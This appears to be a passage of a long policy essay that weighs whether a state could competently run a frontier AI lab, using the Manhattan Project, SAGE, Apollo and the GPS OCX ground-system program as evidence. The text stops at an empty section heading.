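# The track record of governments in complex, fast-moving technology programs, and what it predicts for a government frontier AI lab

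## The question, and how a technology program is judged

A government frontier AI lab is an organization that a state owns, runs or directs and that trains AI models that are among the most capable. Private companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind do most of that work today, but several proposals would change this. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged a program like the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of mental work (Hastings-Woodhouse, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, 2025). In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, with a public fund to hold the shares (Cappelletti, *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct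 ownership*, 2026). By October the journalist Ackerman was calling for outright nationalization (*We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, 2026).

If frontier AI did move into a government project, could the state run it well? States have been building difficult technology since the 1940s, so there is plenty of evidence, but people tend to cite it selectively. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) names the Manhattan Project and the Apollo moon program as the two salient precedents for a national AI project. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank that opposes such a project, instead cites the Civil Aeronautics Board, the agency that once set American airline routes and fares. The board was a regulator, so its record offers little evidence about whether a state can build things.

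### Why the safety case rests on competence

Much of the argument for a government lab is about safety. A single project has no domestic rivals to outrun, so its managers should feel less pressure to skimp on precautions. Intelligence agencies could help protect the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Barnett and Scher, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, say a US national project would make it possible to impose safeguards centrally and would limit the spread of dangerous capabilities. They still rate the risk that it would lose control of the AI as high, and they oppose it.

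Each of these expected benefits depends on a forecast of how an organization will perform. One such benefit is that a single project could slow down at the dangerous moment. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research group Forethought, sets out the reasoning that a larger American lead over China would give the United States more time to pause later, and that pooling all Western computing power should enlarge the lead. But Forethought also expects a centralized project to be more bureaucratic and possibly less inventive. If those losses outweigh the gain from pooled chips, the lead will shrink, and a badly managed lab will have less time for caution and be under more pressure.

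A single project could also either help or hurt security. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND finding that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing model weights. But a single project would attract more serious attacks, and Forethought points out that a very large one, with more people and buildings, could offer spies more ways in than several smaller ones.

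Hastings-Woodhouse also proposes seven safety features for a project under direct US government control, including a board with legal power to block the training of a new model and a risk-monitoring team separate from the people who manage the risks. The board's effectiveness would depend on how well its members can judge test results. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that a project without enough caution and security could damage national security more than the status quo does. Barnett and Scher's list of possible failures includes a rushed project that fails even though AI turns out to be easy to align (to make it behave as intended).

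A government lab could be run competently and still be a bad idea. Forethought tentatively concludes against centralization because it would concentrate power, and a well-run project might concentrate more power than a badly run one.

### Four forms of government lab

Writers on government control often distinguish degrees of it. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* separates "hard" nationalization, meaning outright ownership, from "soft" versions such as equity stakes. Who employs the researchers and who can overrule them matter more for judging whether a state could run a lab. These two criteria give four main forms of government control.

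One is a nationalized company. *Soft Nationalization*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, defines nationalization in the traditional sense as the state bringing private assets under its ownership. The state gets a working team, along with its chips and habits, but has to persuade the team to stay. It might get a similar result without buying anything. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the Defense Production Act gives the president the power to compel companies to accept defense contracts and to control the supply of essential materials, which might include computing power, though lawyers dispute how far the act stretches. Owning a lab does not by itself mean running it. *US senator thinks AI companies should be paying you thousands* (McNeal, 2026) reports that an independent commission could block company decisions under the Sanders plan. Company staff would still train the models. The 5% stake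 that OpenAI discussed giving the US government, reported in Reuters' *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026), would involve the state even less.

A legislature can instead create a new agency with its own staff, budget and legal powers. Congress did this in 1946 with the Atomic Energy Commission, which took over the work of the Manhattan Project. When Congress wrote a general law on federal purchasing in 1949, it specified that nothing in the law should impair the commission's authority to do its job. A new agency can get that kind of exemption more easily than an old one. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) describes a later Sanders bill that would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence to regulate AI rather than build it. The department would write safety rules and approve systems before release. The Atomic Energy Commission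 both developed and regulated nuclear technology until 1974, when Congress split those jobs between two bodies.

The third form is the government-owned, contractor-operated laboratory. Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia's Government Owned/Contractor Operated heritage* traces it to Los Alamos, where the government owned the site, buildings and equipment and the University of California supplied the employees and managers. Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2020) describes a long-standing belief that inflexible federal rules make it hard to recruit and keep scientists. Contractors are exempt from many of those rules. According to the Department of Energy's *DOE Management and Operating Contracts Guide* (2025), about 100,000 contractor employees work under these contracts, compared with about 14,000 employees in the department itself.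 The department sets the objectives and the contractor decides how to meet them. The guide, which is the department's account of its own business model, describes the results favorably, but it also notes that outside critics have complained since the late 1980s that the department does not hold its contractors to account.

The public-private partnership is the loosest arrangement. Government and companies agree how to divide the money, risk and tasks, and the companies stay independent. The Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* proposes one modeled on the American partnership that sped up Covid-19 vaccines. The government would provide security and a regulatory framework.

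Real cases combine these forms. The Atomic Energy Commission was a new agency, but contractor-run laboratories did most of its work. According to the Energy Department's guide, this was because the federal government had neither the physics nor the manufacturing expertise behind the bomb. Frontier AI expertise is also mostly outside government.

### How a program runs

A program is an effort with a set goal, a budget and a responsible office, and contractors usually do most of the work. American weapons programs are a convenient model because their process is explicit. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Acquisitions* divides it into three steps: officials identify a system they need, set a budget for it, and acquire it.

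The first step is to write a requirement, which states what the finished system must do. Officials estimate what the system will cost and how long it will take. Once a senior official approves those estimates and the promised performance, they become the baseline. If the program later exceeds the baseline cost or time, the excess is called an overrun.

The program office then invites bids and chooses a prime contractor, which hires and manages subcontractors. In the Pentagon's system, a program must pass reviews called milestones. It enters detailed engineering after Milestone B and production after Milestone C. Reviewers should check technology maturity at these milestones, meaning how far each critical technology has been shown to work in realistic conditions. Engineers test the system against its specification, and then, ideally, ordinary users test it in conditions close to real service.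 Major programs usually start buying in quantity only after Milestone C, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. After delivery, operation and support may last decades and cost more than development did.

Two things complicate any such history. First, legislators control the money separately and can stop a program regardless of what its engineers have achieved. Congress ordered the Energy Department to terminate the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator planned at $4 billion, after construction had started. Second, officials can revise a program's cost baseline. Suppose they approve a program at $2 billion, raise the baseline to $3 billion halfway through, and finish at $3.1 billion. The overrun is 55% against the original baseline and about 3% against the revised one. Both figures are correct, but press releases tend to use the smaller one.

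### Who pays for an overrun, and who checks

Under a cost-plus contract, the government repays the contractor's costs and adds a fee, while under a fixed-price contract it pays an agreed sum. Suppose a contractor expects a job to cost $100 million and wants $8 million on top, but the job costs $150 million. If the contract is cost-plus with a fixed fee, the government pays $158 million. If it is fixed-price, the government pays $108 million and the contractor loses $42 million.

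A fixed price does not suit every program. When nobody has done the work before, a sensible company will either refuse to commit to a price or pad its bid heavily, and a company that underestimates may cut corners or walk away. A fixed price also needs a stable requirement, since every change reopens the negotiation. Cost-plus contracts suit real research better, but they give the contractor little reason to economize. Officials try to correct this by tying the fee to performance, which creates other problems. For example, the Energy Department's guide cautions officials about letting a contractor earn a missed fee in a later period, because the contractor then gets more than one chance at the same money.

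Outside checks come mainly from auditors. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) examines programs across the government for Congress, including the largest weapons programs every year, and makes recommendations that agencies are free to reject. Inspectors general work inside individual departments, investigate waste and fraud, and report to both Congress and the head of the department. The Energy Department's inspector general audits the laboratory contractors, but each contractor must also run its own internal audits, so contractors do part of the checking themselves. In Britain, the National Audit Office (NAO) examines government spending for Parliament, whose Public Accounts Committee then questions the officials responsible.

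Auditors are best at judging cost and schedule, where they have a baseline to compare with. They are less able to judge whether the system was worth having, and British law does not entitle the NAO to question the merits of a policy's objectives. The public may also never see an audit of a classified program. Hastings-Woodhouse wants an AGI project to have specialized internal auditors in addition to the standard ones.

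### Four measures of success

A technology program can succeed in at least four senses. The system may meet its requirement in realistic use. The program may keep to its original cost and schedule. The result may be worth the money, given what else that money could have bought. The system may arrive before something better makes it obsolete.

Speed, cost and performance trade off against each other, since a manager can often finish sooner by spending more or dropping features. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Sets Guardrails for Pentagon Acquisition Reforms* reported that in January 2026 members of Congress who supported a Pentagon plan to buy weapons faster still insisted on weighing speed against cost and performance.

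A hypothetical case shows how the verdicts can differ. A border agency wants software that finds weapons hidden in cargo by reading X-ray images. Human inspectors find 70% of them. The agency requires the software to find 90%, and sets a baseline of $400 million over five years. In the third year, companies begin selling general-purpose image models that find 97% after a few weeks of adaptation, for $5 million a year. The agency's contract specifies a different design, so work continues as planned.

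| Measure | Point of comparison | Result in year five | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did it work? | Requirement of 90% | 91% | Pass |
| Cost and time | $400 million, five years | $390 million, five years | Pass |
| Worth having? | Inspectors alone, 70% | 21 points better, for $390 million | Arguable |
| In time? | Commercial model, 97% | 91% | Fail |

An auditor who judged this program only against its baseline would call it exemplary. If the agency had instead spent $600 million, finished in two years and left room to swap in newer models, the same auditor would have recorded a 50% overrun, even though the ports would have had a useful system three years earlier.

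### Complexity, speed and software

A program is complex when its parts, often built by many organizations, depend on each other so closely that changing one forces changes to others, and tests of the parts do not reliably predict how the whole will behave. It is fast-moving when the best available technology changes materially between when officials set the requirements and when the system arrives. That depends on the field as much as on the program, since a ten-year schedule that is tolerable for a bridge is far too slow for a computer. Hastings-Woodhouse gives an example from AI, in which OpenAI's o1 model scored 2% on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, and its successor o3, released months later, scored 25%. A five-year plan based on o1's score would have been out of date within months.

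Software makes both problems worse. Its requirements change more, partly because changing code looks easy and partly because users often discover what they need only when they have something to try. Progress is also hard to see. A visitor to a shipyard can count finished hull sections, but a program that is "90% complete" by lines of code may have its worst faults still to come. Separate teams write components to a shared description of how they should connect, and they tend to integrate them only near the end, when most of the money has been spent and mistakes cost the most to fix.

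The usual remedy is iterative development, which means building a small working version early, testing it with users and extending it in short cycles. This is hard to do when the government settles the requirement before it awards the contract. The Pentagon's gates also fit software poorly. Copying a finished program costs almost nothing, so most of the development money has already been spent by the time a software project reaches the equivalent of Milestone C.

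A frontier AI model is odder still, because engineers train it instead of writing out its behavior line by line. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that new capabilities can surprise even the developers, who do not fully understand how performance follows from computing power. Officials could specify a data center in the ordinary way, down to the megawatt. They could also set targets for the model that will run in it, but they could not predict with much confidence what the model will be able to do.

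## The Manhattan Project, SAGE and Apollo, 1942 to 1972

Much of the evidence that a government can manage frontier research comes from the Manhattan Project, Apollo and SAGE, a less famous American program. SAGE, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, connected radars and computers into an air defense network and is probably the closest of the three to a modern software project.

### The Manhattan Project and parallel development

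The Army Corps of Engineers ran the Manhattan Project under General Leslie Groves. Plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, enriched uranium, reactors at Hanford, Washington, made plutonium, and the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico designed the bombs. According to *Project Management in Extreme Situations*, the work took just under three years and employed 130,000 people at its peak. Stine (2009), in *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, puts the cost at $2.2 billion from 1942 to 1946, or about $22 billion in 2008 dollars. That was about fifteen times the original estimate of about $148 million, although the estimate covered only 1942 to 1944. Hardly anyone was in a position to object, since the Secretary of War discouraged members of Congress from asking questions. In February 1944, congressional leaders gave the project what amounted to a blank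 check while knowing almost nothing about it.

Groves could not have set a sound baseline anyway. In October 1942 he asked scientists in Chicago how accurately they could estimate the material needed for one bomb, and they said within a factor of ten. If they estimated 100 pounds of plutonium, the true figure might be ten pounds or a thousand. Lenfle (2011), in *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty*, quotes Groves comparing himself to a caterer who must be ready for between ten and a thousand guests.

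An atomic bomb needs a material whose atoms split when neutrons hit them and release more neutrons, which split more atoms. The two candidates were uranium 235 and plutonium. Uranium 235 was fairly well understood, but it makes up only 0.72% of natural uranium and differs in mass from the common form by about 1%, so it is very hard to separate. Plutonium is easier to separate because it can be done chemically, but reactors had to make it first, and scientists knew almost nothing about how it behaved.

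Groves and his scientific advisers decided to pursue both. For uranium they built two kinds of separation plant, one that used magnets and one that forced gas through porous barriers. Los Alamos gave priority to a "gun" bomb, which fires one piece of material into another. As a backup, a small group worked on implosion, in which explosives crush a ball of plutonium from all sides. The chemist James Conant, one of the advisers, had warned in 1942 that anyone who discarded methods early might be "betting on the slower horse unconsciously." The managers also skipped the pilot plants, and the chemical company DuPont designed and built Hanford while scientists were still working out the science.

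By the spring of 1944 the project was in serious trouble. Neither uranium plant was enriching the metal enough. In April, Los Alamos received its first plutonium from a reactor and found that the atoms split spontaneously five times as often as in earlier samples. In a gun-type bomb, which fires one piece of material into another, the plutonium would start a chain reaction before the pieces met, and the bomb would fizzle. The gun design could still work with uranium, but the project didn't have enough enriched uranium to use it and had no workable design for a plutonium bomb.

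Two changes rescued the Manhattan Project in 1944. In July the laboratory's director, Robert Oppenheimer, reorganized Los Alamos around implosion in about two weeks. He could do this because a small backup group already had important findings. Oppenheimer had also suggested a third separation method, thermal diffusion, which the project had rejected at the start. It could enrich uranium only slightly, but its output could feed the other plants. Groves gave a contractor 90 days to build 21 copies of an experimental Navy unit. By April 1945 the three processes were working in series, each enriching the product of the one before. The Hiroshima bomb was a uranium gun, and the Nagasaki bomb was a plutonium implosion device.

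The case for parallel development is partly arithmetic. Suppose each route has a 50% chance of working in time. Two routes give a 75% chance that at least one works, three give 87.5%, and four about 94%. Each extra route adds half as much as the one before, so it makes sense to keep adding routes until the next costs more than the extra chance is worth. This assumes the routes fail independently, but one mistake about the physics could make several fail together. Economists at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the Air Force, concluded in the 1950s that the benefit falls quickly beyond three or four routes. One of them, Richard Nelson, recommended parallel development when nobody knows enough to choose a route and there is no time to try them in turn. He thought that with more time it would be better to do more research first.

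Lenfle adds to this theory that the routes need not compete to the end. Groves treated them as rivals until 1944, and the breakthrough on uranium came from combining them.

The Manhattan Project broke most of the rules of ordinary acquisition, which would have required mature technology before full-scale construction. Lenfle and Christoph Loch, in a passage reproduced in Acquisition Talk's *The Manhattan Project did not follow so-called “best practices” for management* (2020), report that experienced project managers react with distaste when they hear how the project really worked. But money and parallel routes would not have been enough earlier. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (Levin and Maas, 2020) argues that even 40% of American output, spent from 1932, would probably not have produced a bomb by 1935, because scientists had not yet broken the problem into parts that engineers could work on.

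### SAGE and the first very large program

After the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, the US Air Force wanted a defense against bombers. SAGE's computers were to combine reports from many radars, track every aircraft and help operators direct fighters to intercept the hostile ones. MIT's Lincoln Laboratory led the design, IBM built the computers, and the System Development Corporation, an offshoot of RAND, took over the programming. Estimates of the total cost range from about $4 billion to $12 billion in the dollars of the time. Even the highest estimate, spread over ten years, is only about 0.2% of American output a year.

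Before SAGE, a capable engineer could usually understand the whole of a program. SAGE's program was too large for that, and it had to respond in real time and run reliably for years at many sites. The world had only a handful of trained programmers, so the laboratory had to recruit and train its own. Benington first described the work at a 1956 symposium, in *Production of Large Computer Programs*. The other speakers hoped to get costs below $1 per instruction, and were somewhat dismayed to hear that SAGE's were at least $50. The software eventually grew to nearly half a million instructions. Only about a quarter of them performed air defense, and the rest helped programmers write, test and document that quarter.

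At $50 each, half a million instructions would have cost $25 million, a small fraction of the billions spent on the network. The software affected the schedule much more than the budget. The first version was a year late, partly because the managers chose to build programming tools before the program. That decision seems to have helped later, since dozens of modifications were installed at dozens of sites with delays of at most several weeks.

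In 1983, Benington thought the biggest mistake had been to jump from a working prototype of 35,000 instructions, which 20 people understood in detail, to a new program of more than 100,000. Benington would have moved the prototype almost unchanged onto the new computer and then extended it, and estimated that this would have halved the software's development cost. This is an early argument for iterative development, but it is one participant's judgment made long afterwards.

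SAGE worked in exercises, where its centers tracked aircraft and guided interceptors, but no enemy attack ever tested it. It was designed for the bomber threat of the early 1950s and could not stop missiles. The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957, about a year before the first SAGE center began operating, and missiles were becoming the main threat by the time the network was complete in the early 1960s. SAGE kept some value because Soviet bombers still existed, and the Air Force ran it until the early 1980s. The program's less direct benefits may have lasted longer. It trained thousands of programmers, and IBM applied what it had learned to the first large airline reservation system.

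### How NASA managed Apollo

In May 1961 President Kennedy set the goal of landing a man on the moon and returning him safely before the end of the decade. Stine puts the cost of Apollo at $19.4 billion from 1960 to 1973, or about $98 billion in 2008 dollars, though another NASA figure is $25.4 billion. About 400,000 people worked on it at its peak, but NASA had only about 36,000 employees and spent well over three-quarters of its budget on contractors.

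Those employees included engineers who could do the contractors' work themselves. The rocket team under Wernher von Braun in Huntsville, Alabama, had built early Saturn stages in its own workshops before companies took over production. Their expertise allowed NASA to question a contractor's design or test results on technical grounds.

George Mueller, who took charge of NASA's human spaceflight in 1963, overruled von Braun's engineers on how to test the Saturn V moon rocket. They planned to test it one stage at a time, with dummy stages on top, adding each live stage only after the previous one had worked. Mueller ordered all-up testing, in which the first flight would use every live stage and a real spacecraft. This saved several rockets and perhaps a year or more. The risk was that an early failure would destroy the spacecraft and upper stages before the engineers could test them. The first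 Saturn V flew successfully in November 1967. The second, in April 1968, shook violently and lost two engines, but NASA diagnosed the faults and put three astronauts on the third, which sent them around the moon that December.

All-up testing depended on thorough work on the ground. NASA's *What Made Apollo A Success* describes tests of complete spacecraft, including some in vacuum chambers that reproduced the heat and cold of space. After these tests, no spacecraft had a thermal problem on the way to the moon.

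The other main tool was configuration control, which means that nobody may change an approved design without formal permission and managers always know which version they have. NASA assumed that any change was undesirable, because it voided all previous test and flight experience. Panels ruled on small hardware changes and on computer programs, and a senior board ruled on anything that could affect a schedule or a mission. Interface control documents controlled changes at the points where one contractor's equipment met another's. Apollo Explorer's *Moonport* dates this system from February 1963 and describes hundreds of such documents, covering thousands of items.

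None of this prevented the Apollo 1 fire. On January 27, 1967, Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee died in their spacecraft during a launch rehearsal. The cabin was filled with pure oxygen at high pressure and contained poor wiring and a lot of flammable material. The hatch opened inward, so the crew could not get out. NASA had not classed the rehearsal as hazardous, because the rocket contained no fuel.

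NASA's review board found fault with both the agency and its contractor, North American Aviation. When the company delivered the spacecraft, it had not carried out 113 significant engineering orders, and it issued 623 more after delivery. Some of the latest were missing from the configuration records at the time of the fire. In late 1965 Samuel Phillips, the Air Force general who directed Apollo, had sent the company a harsh review of its delays, costs and workmanship. NASA knew that its contractor was in trouble, but its own engineers had accepted the oxygen and the hatch. Both organizations changed managers, and the next crew did not fly until October 1968.

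### The guidance software and the crisis of 1966

NASA awarded Apollo's first major contract, for the guidance system, to the MIT Instrumentation Laboratory without a competition, 76 days after Kennedy's speech. The laboratory had designed the guidance for the Navy's Polaris missile. *MIT's Role in Project Apollo* (Johnson and Giller, 1971) describes the software the laboratory wrote for Apollo. Each mission to the moon carried two computers, one in the command module and one in the lunar lander. Each computer had 36,864 words of permanent memory and 2,048 words that could change in flight, about 76 kilobytes in all. Workers made the permanent memory by threading wires through or around tiny magnetic rings, and any mistake meant a costly rebuild, according to Kansas State University's *Software Engineering*.

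Software had little prestige at first. Richard Battin, who was in charge of it, recalls in *Some Funny Things Happened on the Way to the Moon* that his wife asked him not to tell their friends about the job. The laboratory began with engineers who learned to program, because it thought this was easier than teaching engineering to programmers. But there were too few of these engineers, and Johnson and Giller admit to a major underestimate of the testing needed.

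By 1966 the laboratory was developing five versions of the flight software and running out of memory. On May 13 NASA and MIT held the first of three "Black Friday" meetings to delete every routine they could do without. The meetings became emotional because the engineers disagreed about which routines were essential. At about the same time, NASA learned that the software would be late and sent one of its engineers, Bill Tindall, to Cambridge. A memo of June 6, discussed by Entropic Thoughts, shows Tindall going through the schedule with the laboratory's staff. Battin told Universe Today that Tindall "sort of took over," and that the laboratory could never have met the schedule the way it had been working. The laboratory eventually had 350 people working on the software, who put in about 1,400 person-years.

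NASA controlled the software through documents and meetings. For each mission, a Guidance System Operations Plan set out what the software had to do, and the plan grew from one small volume to six. A Software Control Board approved changes. From 1967, astronauts, flight controllers and contractors met regularly with officials who had the authority to settle disputes on the spot.

Alongside the formal paperwork, Apollo's programmers kept rewriting the guidance software. The Shape of Code's *Apollo guidance computer software development process* (2025) uses figures from a 1972 thesis to show that they wrote four times as many instructions across all the releases as the final one contained, a sign of iterative development. The work cost about $57 million, of which 45% went to computer time and only 14% to coding. In a memoir quoted in the comments on the same page, the programmer Don Eyles describes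 building an improvement unofficially and sending it to the flight simulators to win support before asking for approval.

The bigger weakness was communication between groups. Johnson and Giller write that bad news slowed as it moved up the management line because each person first hoped to find that it was exaggerated. Other contractors would not formally release data that might still change, so the programmers telephoned people they knew, which did not always work. On an unmanned test flight in January 1968, the lander's software shut down a healthy engine. Engineers had decided to open a fuel valve later than usual, so the engine built up thrust more slowly, and the software registered the delay as a failure. A small adjustment would have prevented the shutdown, but "nobody told us," writes Eyles (2004) in *Tales from the Lunar Module Guidance Computer*.

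### The Apollo 11 alarms

On July 20, 1969, as Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin descended toward the moon, their computer displayed alarm 1202. In Houston, a 26-year-old guidance officer, Steve Bales, had to decide whether to abort. In a recent review, Bales and others had judged this alarm acceptable unless it came too often or the lander strayed off course. Jack Garman of NASA and Russ Larson of MIT both supported continuing, and Bales gave the go-ahead.

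The alarm meant the computer didn't have enough time to finish its work. It ran its tasks in order of priority, and every two seconds it started a long one that handled navigation, guidance and the throttle. During the descent, these tasks left only about 10% of the computer's time free. A fault in the connection to the rendezvous radar, which the crew would need only for the flight back up, was sending the computer thousands of false signals a second and using up about 13% of its time. The long task could no longer finish before the next copy of it began. Each unfinished copy took up some memory, and when none was left, the computer raised the alarm and restarted.

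The restart saved the landing. About a year earlier, the programmers had been asked to write the software so that the computer could be switched off and on in mid-descent without harm. When it restarted, the computer therefore resumed the essential work from the last saved point, kept only the newest copy of the long task and dropped less important jobs. It did this five times in about four minutes. Eyles argues that the system would have broken down completely under the more conventional scheme of fixed time slots.

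The fault came from an incomplete interface control document, which required two electrical signals to have the same frequency but did not require their peaks to coincide. Testers had noticed and recorded the problem on an earlier lander, but nobody fixed it, so the defect stayed in the configuration-controlled design that flew to the moon.

### Testing the claim of state competence

| | Manhattan Project | SAGE | Apollo |
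|---|---|---|---|
| Cost in dollars of the time | $2.2 billion | Roughly $4–12 billion | $19.4 billion |
| Share of US output | 0.4% in peak year | Up to about 0.2% a year | 0.4% in peak year |
| Some of the main builders | DuPont, University of California | MIT, IBM, System Development Corporation | North American, Grumman, MIT |
| Main customer | Army | Air Force | NASA |

A comparison in Stine's report suggests that money alone does not explain the success of Apollo and the Manhattan Project. From 1975 to 1980 the federal government spent about $7 billion a year, in 2008 dollars, on new energy technology, which matches Apollo's annual average. Most observers consider that effort much less successful. Stine points to two differences. Apollo and the Manhattan Project each had one goal that anyone could check, whereas the energy programs were meant to make energy cheap, clean and varied at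 once, and those aims sometimes conflicted. The energy programs also had to persuade private buyers to switch from existing fuels, while the bomb and the moon rocket had a single customer, the government, which hardly cared about price.

This second difference also meant that there was no commercial alternative. No company was going to sell the Army a bomb or NASA a cheaper moon landing, so neither program could lose to a better product halfway through, and no private rival could hire away its staff to do the same work. SAGE did face something like competition from Soviet missile designers, whose work made it less useful.

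Rivalry with an enemy loosened the budget and the rules. In peacetime, Congress probably would not have approved nearly unlimited funding, and DuPont probably would not have agreed, as it did in 1942, to build Hanford for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. But a rival, a fixed goal and a government customer do not guarantee success. The Soviet moon program had all three, yet its design bureaus feuded, its engineers never test-fired the complete first stage of the N1 rocket on the ground, and all four N1 launches between 1969 and 1972 failed. The comparison is imperfect because the Soviet program had less money than Apollo, but it suggests that NASA's management mattered.

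Companies and universities did most of the building in all three programs. The government chose the goal, paid for several routes or several contractors, and employed people such as Groves, Mueller and Tindall, who could tell when the work was going wrong and had the power to change it. Managing a program this way is a narrower skill than building the technology, and governments may not keep it. NASA's later programs had a much more mixed record.

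## GPS and its failed replacement ground system, 1973 to 2026

The US Air Force led the development of the Global Positioning System (GPS) between 1973 and 1995, and billions of people now use it. The Air Force later began developing new ground software for the satellites, and the Space Force took over that work after splitting off from the Air Force in 2019. The Pentagon canceled the software in April 2026, after 16 years of development and before it had ever controlled the constellation.

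### How GPS finds a position

Each GPS satellite carries atomic clocks and broadcasts the time and its position. A receiver works out how long the signal took to arrive and uses that to calculate its distance from the satellite. A signal from directly overhead travels about 20,200 kilometers in 67 thousandths of a second.

If the receiver had a perfect clock, the distances to three satellites would be enough to fix its position. But receivers have cheap clocks, and an error of one millionth of a second makes every distance wrong by 300 meters. Since the error is the same for every satellite, the receiver can treat it as a fourth unknown and use a fourth satellite to find it. The measured distance to satellite *i* is

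ρᵢ = √((x − xᵢ)² + (y − yᵢ)² + (z − zᵢ)²) + cb

where (xᵢ, yᵢ, zᵢ) is the satellite's position, (x, y, z) is the receiver's, c is the speed of light and b is the receiver's clock error. Four satellites give four equations, which the receiver solves for x, y, z and b.

This only works if the satellites broadcast the right time and position, but their clocks and orbits drift. Stations around the world track the satellites, and a control center in Colorado estimates each one's orbit and clock error and sends it corrections. Operators use the same ground system to maneuver satellites and deal with faults. A bad enough error in its software could affect every GPS user at once.

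### Building GPS

In the 1960s the Navy and the Air Force worked on competing designs for satellite navigation. The Navy already had a system called Transit, but users could wait an hour or more between position fixes, and it was of little use to aircraft. The Naval Research Laboratory began putting precise clocks into orbit in 1967 under a project called Timation. The Air Force's Project 621B developed a signal that resisted jamming and let all the satellites share one frequency.

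In 1973 the Pentagon put the Air Force in charge of a joint program office, which included officers from the other services and was directed by Colonel Bradford Parkinson. A review board rejected Parkinson's first proposal that August because it was too close to the Air Force's design. Parkinson and about a dozen colleagues reworked it over the Labor Day weekend, keeping the Air Force signal but adopting orbits and satellite clocks much like the Navy's. The board approved the revision in December. Veterans of the Air Force and Navy projects have argued ever since about who invented GPS.

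The board approved only a small test constellation at first. Parkinson gave the office two goals that anyone could check: to drop five bombs in the same hole and to build a receiver for less than $10,000. Before they had satellites to use, engineers tested receivers in the Arizona desert with transmitters on the ground. The first satellite went up in February 1978, and by the end of the year there were four, enough to fix a position in three dimensions for a few hours a day.

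The program kept running into budget trouble even after good test results. The Air Force had to pay for a system that every service would use, and many of its leaders preferred to buy aircraft. In 1979 the Office of the Secretary of Defense cut about $500 million, or 30%, from the planned budget for 1981 to 1986, which reduced the planned constellation from 24 satellites to 18. In the early 1980s the Air Force tried to stop funding GPS altogether, but officials above it restored the money, partly because the satellites also carried sensors to detect nuclear explosions. The operational satellites were supposed to fly on the space shuttle, but after Challenger broke apart in 1986 they had to wait for a new rocket, and they began launching in 1989.

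The Air Force declared GPS fully operational, with 24 satellites, in 1995, though the original plan had set a target of about 1984. Cost estimates range from about $5 billion, without receivers, to about $12 billion. An auditor in 1985 could reasonably have called GPS a troubled program.

### How civilians took over GPS

The planners expected some civilian use, but they designed the civilian signal partly to help military receivers lock on to the protected one. The civilian signal turned out to be much more accurate than they had intended, so from 1990 the Pentagon degraded its accuracy to about 100 meters. President Reagan had already promised civilians free access in 1983, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed off course, killing 269 people.

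Surveyors were among the first to buy receivers, because GPS saved them days of work even if they had to wait for the few satellites then in orbit to pass overhead. In the Gulf War of 1991, the military didn't have enough of its own receivers and bought thousands of civilian ones, so the Pentagon turned off the degradation during the fighting. President Clinton ended it for good in May 2000.

Because the government published the details of the civilian signal and charged nothing for it, any company could build a receiver without permission. Phone networks, banks and power companies now use GPS to synchronize their clocks. *Global Positioning System (GPS) Enterprise*, by the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E), puts the number of daily civilian users in the billions. Most of the value of GPS probably comes from uses that were not in the 1973 requirements.

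### OCX and the first warnings

The current ground system, the Architecture Evolution Plan (AEP), went into service in 2007. That year the Air Force began work on its replacement, the Next Generation Operational Control System (OCX). OCX was supposed to control a new generation of satellites (GPS III), manage their new signals, and resist cyberattacks better than AEP.

In 2010 the Air Force gave Raytheon, now part of RTX, an $886 million contract to develop the main software. *GAO Lambasts Air Force, Chides DOD, Over GPS OCX Ground Segment Acquisition* gives delivery dates of August 2015 for Block 1 and March 2016 for Block 2. The contract was cost-plus, with fees tied to performance.

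By 2015 Raytheon's contract had grown to $1.98 billion, and the program needed four more years. According to GAO's *GPS* (2015), the Air Force had started development before completing preliminary reviews, and had consistently given the Office of the Secretary of Defense a more optimistic account of progress than independent assessors did. Inside GNSS's *GAO: OCX Problems Threaten GPS Constellation* reports that Raytheon had also expected the Air Force to waive some cybersecurity requirements, as it had on other programs, but the Air Force did not. In July 2015 an official review board blamed an unrealistic schedule, poor systems engineering at Raytheon, confusion about the cybersecurity requirements, an overcomplicated fee structure and high turnover among government staff.

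In 2016 the program's growing cost triggered the Nunn-McCurdy law, which makes the Pentagon justify continuing a program whose costs have risen past a set limit. Officials considered canceling the program but decided that was unworkable because a new ground system would take too long to design and field, according to a Pentagon article that Eurasia Review reprinted as *DoD Decision Breathes New Life Into Critical OCX Satellite Program*.

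Raytheon delivered one useful piece, Block 0, in 2017. It could launch and check out GPS III satellites but not operate them afterwards. The program then merged Blocks 1 and 2 into a single delivery, giving up a chance to put part of the software into service sooner. Because the new satellites were about to launch without a ground system to control them, the Air Force gave Lockheed Martin a $462 million contract to upgrade the old system, SpaceNews reported.

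OCX's managers adopted some iterative development methods but still worked to a fixed list of requirements. They told GAO that defining a minimum viable product, the smallest version useful to operators, would be "going backwards". DOT&E blamed the later delays mainly on the contractor's inadequate testing, its inexperience with agile coding (a form of iterative development), and software components that did not yet work together.

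### Integration tests and cancellation

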